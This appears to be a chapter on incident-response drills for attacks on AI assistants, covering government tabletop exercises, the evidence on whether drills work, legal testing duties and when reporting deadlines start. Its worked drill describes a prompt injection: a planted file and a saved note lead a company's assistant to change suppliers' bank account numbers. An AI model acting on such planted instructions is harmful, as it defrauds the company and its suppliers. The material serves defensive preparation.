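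### A worked exercise for the manufacturer

In this invented drill, the organisers copy the assistant, the document store and the finance database to a separate system with the same logging settings as the live one. They plant a file containing an instruction for the assistant to change suppliers' account numbers and save the same instruction as a note. They then run 200 scripted requests. The model reads the planted passage in 16 sessions and only the note in 4 others, so 20 sessions are affected. If the model ignores the instruction, the organisers replay a prepared tool call so that the exercise can continue.

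The responders know that a drill is under way, but not what kind of attack to expect.

| Time | Input | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The assistant changes the first account number, and the organisers say nothing | Does anyone notice and report it? |
| 10:30 | An organiser playing the supplier phones to ask why a payment notice shows the wrong account | Is this an incident, and who takes charge? |
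| 10:50 | Finance reports that a payment run starts at noon | Stop the payments, withdraw the tool or switch off the assistant? |
| 11:20 | The employee who saved the file offers to delete it | Copy it first? |
| 12:30 | The assistant changes another account number because of the saved note | Is the attack still going on? |
| 14:00 | A lawyer asks when the company discovered the incident | Which time goes in the record, and why? |
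| 15:00 | The organisers hand over ten questions about the attack | Which record supports each answer? |

The organisers skip the phone call if someone has already reported the problem. Before the drill, they set pass marks that allow an hour each for detection and containment, which leaves another hour before the payment run.

Suppose the responders record a possible incident at 10:35, five minutes after the call. At 11:10 they remove the file from the search index and declare the attack contained. The 12:30 edit shows that it was not, and they withdraw the editing tool at 12:50.

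| Measure | How the organisers calculate it | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful edit until someone records a possible incident | 60 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Time to contain | From detection until the assistant can no longer make harmful edits | 60 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Affected sessions found | Sessions correctly listed, out of 20 | At least 19, with no more than 5 listed wrongly | 16, with none listed wrongly |
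| Questions answerable from the logs | Answers with a record to support them, out of 10 | At least 9 | 6 |

The responders reported containing the attack in 35 minutes. The organisers put it at 135 minutes because they counted until the assistant could do no more harm. The responders also missed the four sessions that had read the note, because they searched only for sessions that had retrieved the file. The test limits how many sessions a team can wrongly list as affected, because a team could otherwise find every affected session by listing all 200.

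The ten questions should include what text the model received, which session created the note, what the old account numbers were and whether anyone approved the edits. A correct guess doesn't count as an answer, and for each of the four unanswered questions, the company has to start keeping a record or keep it for longer. In a tabletop version, the organisers would have supplied the missing facts, and the responders might have scored ten out of ten.

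The detection time in the test is probably shorter than it would be in a real attack. The responders were expecting an attack and still needed a phone call to notice it, and in the real case that call took five weeks to come. Only an unannounced attack on the live system would show how long the company takes to notice on an ordinary day.

A second drill should use a different attack, because repeating the first would mostly test whether the responders remembered to check the notes. The organisers could also include a supplier that really has changed banks, to identify responders who would do well in the first drill by stopping every payment after any odd phone call.

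### Exercises that governments have run

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two AI tabletop exercises in 2024. CISA described the first as the federal government's inaugural exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours working through an attack on a system that used AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. Its participants were AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI.

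CISA aimed to explore how organisations share information and to find weaknesses in their plans. Discussion suits both aims, but it can't show whether a participant's logs would have contained anything worth sharing.

In 2025, the research organisation RAND ran exercises about a crisis it called the "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants considered three capabilities most important: a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and more resilient infrastructure.

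*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports more specific findings from three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards was released for anyone to download, so the government could no longer control the danger by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

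The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. They also relied on the developer's possibly biased assessment of its own model. Shamir and colleagues list agreed thresholds and independent technical capacity among the participants' priorities.

Both findings apply to a company whose AI assistant is attacked, as in the supplier case, even though the scenario was about criminals using a model. The manufacturer's staff could spend a morning arguing over whether a wrong account number is a security incident or a typing error. A threshold such as "any unexplained change to bank details counts as an incident until someone explains it" would settle that in advance. A company that relies on its provider's logs is also in much the same position as the officials who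 relied on the developer.

Financial authorities have held larger exercises on cyberattacks in general. On 18 May 2026, the G7's Cyber Expert Group rehearsed the response to a large attack across all G7 jurisdictions. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The Bank of Canada (2026) says that the exercise tested improvements identified in earlier simulations, and that the group has adopted a strategy to hold exercises more often. The Bank's statement that the exercise "successfully concluded" does not show how well participants responded.

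The G7 has planned an exercise specifically on AI but has not yet held it. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October, a day after G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok. Officials had not set a date. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) compares the planned scenarios to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years.

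### Do exercises improve later performance?

People who have practised will probably respond better, but the evidence is thin, especially for AI incidents, and much of it consists of participants' opinions. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a large national cyber exercise, bases its findings on the planning, observation during the exercise, and questionnaires and evaluation meetings afterwards. It reports that organisations still have trouble connecting their technical response with their business response, which matches the gap between the manufacturer's security team and its finance department. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show that the participants handled their next real incident any better.

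In IBM's 2023 study of data breaches, organisations with high levels of response planning and testing had costs $1.49 million lower than those with low levels. This is a correlation, and organisations that test their plans probably also have larger security teams, better records and more careful managers, any of which could reduce the cost of a breach. The figure also combines planning with testing, so it doesn't measure what an exercise adds to a good plan.

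A better study would choose at random which teams get an exercise, then give every team the same unannounced seeded attack a few months later. It would need many teams. Suppose 16 of 20 practised teams contained the attack in time, compared with 12 of 20 unpractised ones. If practice made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 15% of the time. Few organisations would let researchers attack their live systems, and fewer still would agree to go without training for a comparison.

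A single company can learn something from its own results if it measures the same times in every drill and varies the attack. Even then, a better time in the fourth drill could be due to a new logging tool or to responders having learned how the organisers think. Regardless of this research, the manufacturer's strongest reason to hold a drill is that it can reveal missing records while there is still time to start keeping them.

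### Which laws require a test

The main AI laws cover incident reporting more than response drills. California's SB 53, which has applied to the largest AI developers since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law does not require a drill, so a developer could publish a response process it had never tried.

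New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could ask a developer to show that its response plan works, but an audit that only reviews documents would not test the plan.

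Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems before selling them, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. These tests cover how the system behaves, not how the company responds to incidents, so a company could pass them even if its response team had never opened the logs.

Banks and insurers in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Article 11 requires them to test their response and recovery plans at least once a year. Under Article 26, those that regulators select must also undergo simulated attacks on live systems, generally every three years. A bank that relied on an AI assistant for an important function might have to include it in these tests, but the manufacturer has no such duty.

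### When the reporting clock starts

A reporting deadline falls a set number of hours or days after some event, and the choice of event can matter more than the number. Suppose a detector had flagged the supplier's file two days after the edit and nobody had read the alert. The supplier's letter arrived on day 38. Investigators found the planted text on day 41, and by day 47 they had done enough reruns to conclude that it caused the edit.

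| What counts as discovery | Day | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert that nobody read | 2 | Day 5 | Day 17 |
| The supplier's letter | 38 | Day 41 | Day 53 |
| Finding the planted text | 41 | Day 44 | Day 56 |
| Concluding that the text caused the edit | 47 | Day 50 | Day 62 |

If the unread alert counts, both deadlines passed before anyone at the company knew that something was wrong.

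Laws differ on how soon an incident must be reported and on what counts as discovering it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows 72 hours from when an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach of personal data, which regulators take to mean reasonably certain that one has occurred. US health privacy rules are stricter and treat a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence, so the deadline could run from an alert that nobody read.

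Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system generally has to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The EU's rules for banks similarly require a first report within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. Because the outer limits run from awareness, a company can't keep postponing its report by taking longer to reach a conclusion about the incident.

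Most of these duties would not cover the supplier fraud. SB 53's definition covers only very serious events, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The data protection rules might apply if the supplier were a sole trader, because a sole trader's bank details are personal data.

When a reporting deadline runs from actual discovery, a company with poor records may never have to report an incident that a company with good records would find and have to report. In the supplier case, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would bring the report forward by 12 days, but the attack went unnoticed for 38 days. Requiring companies to test detection could shorten the total delay more than a tighter deadline would.

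The lawyer's question at 14:00 in the drill is meant to make responders record when they first saw a warning, when they understood it and who decided that it was an incident. People may later disagree about those times. OpenAI had nearly all the facts about its agents by 5 July 2026 but did not connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July. If a 15-day deadline had applied, it would have expired on 20 July if counted from the first date, or on 4 August if counted from the second.
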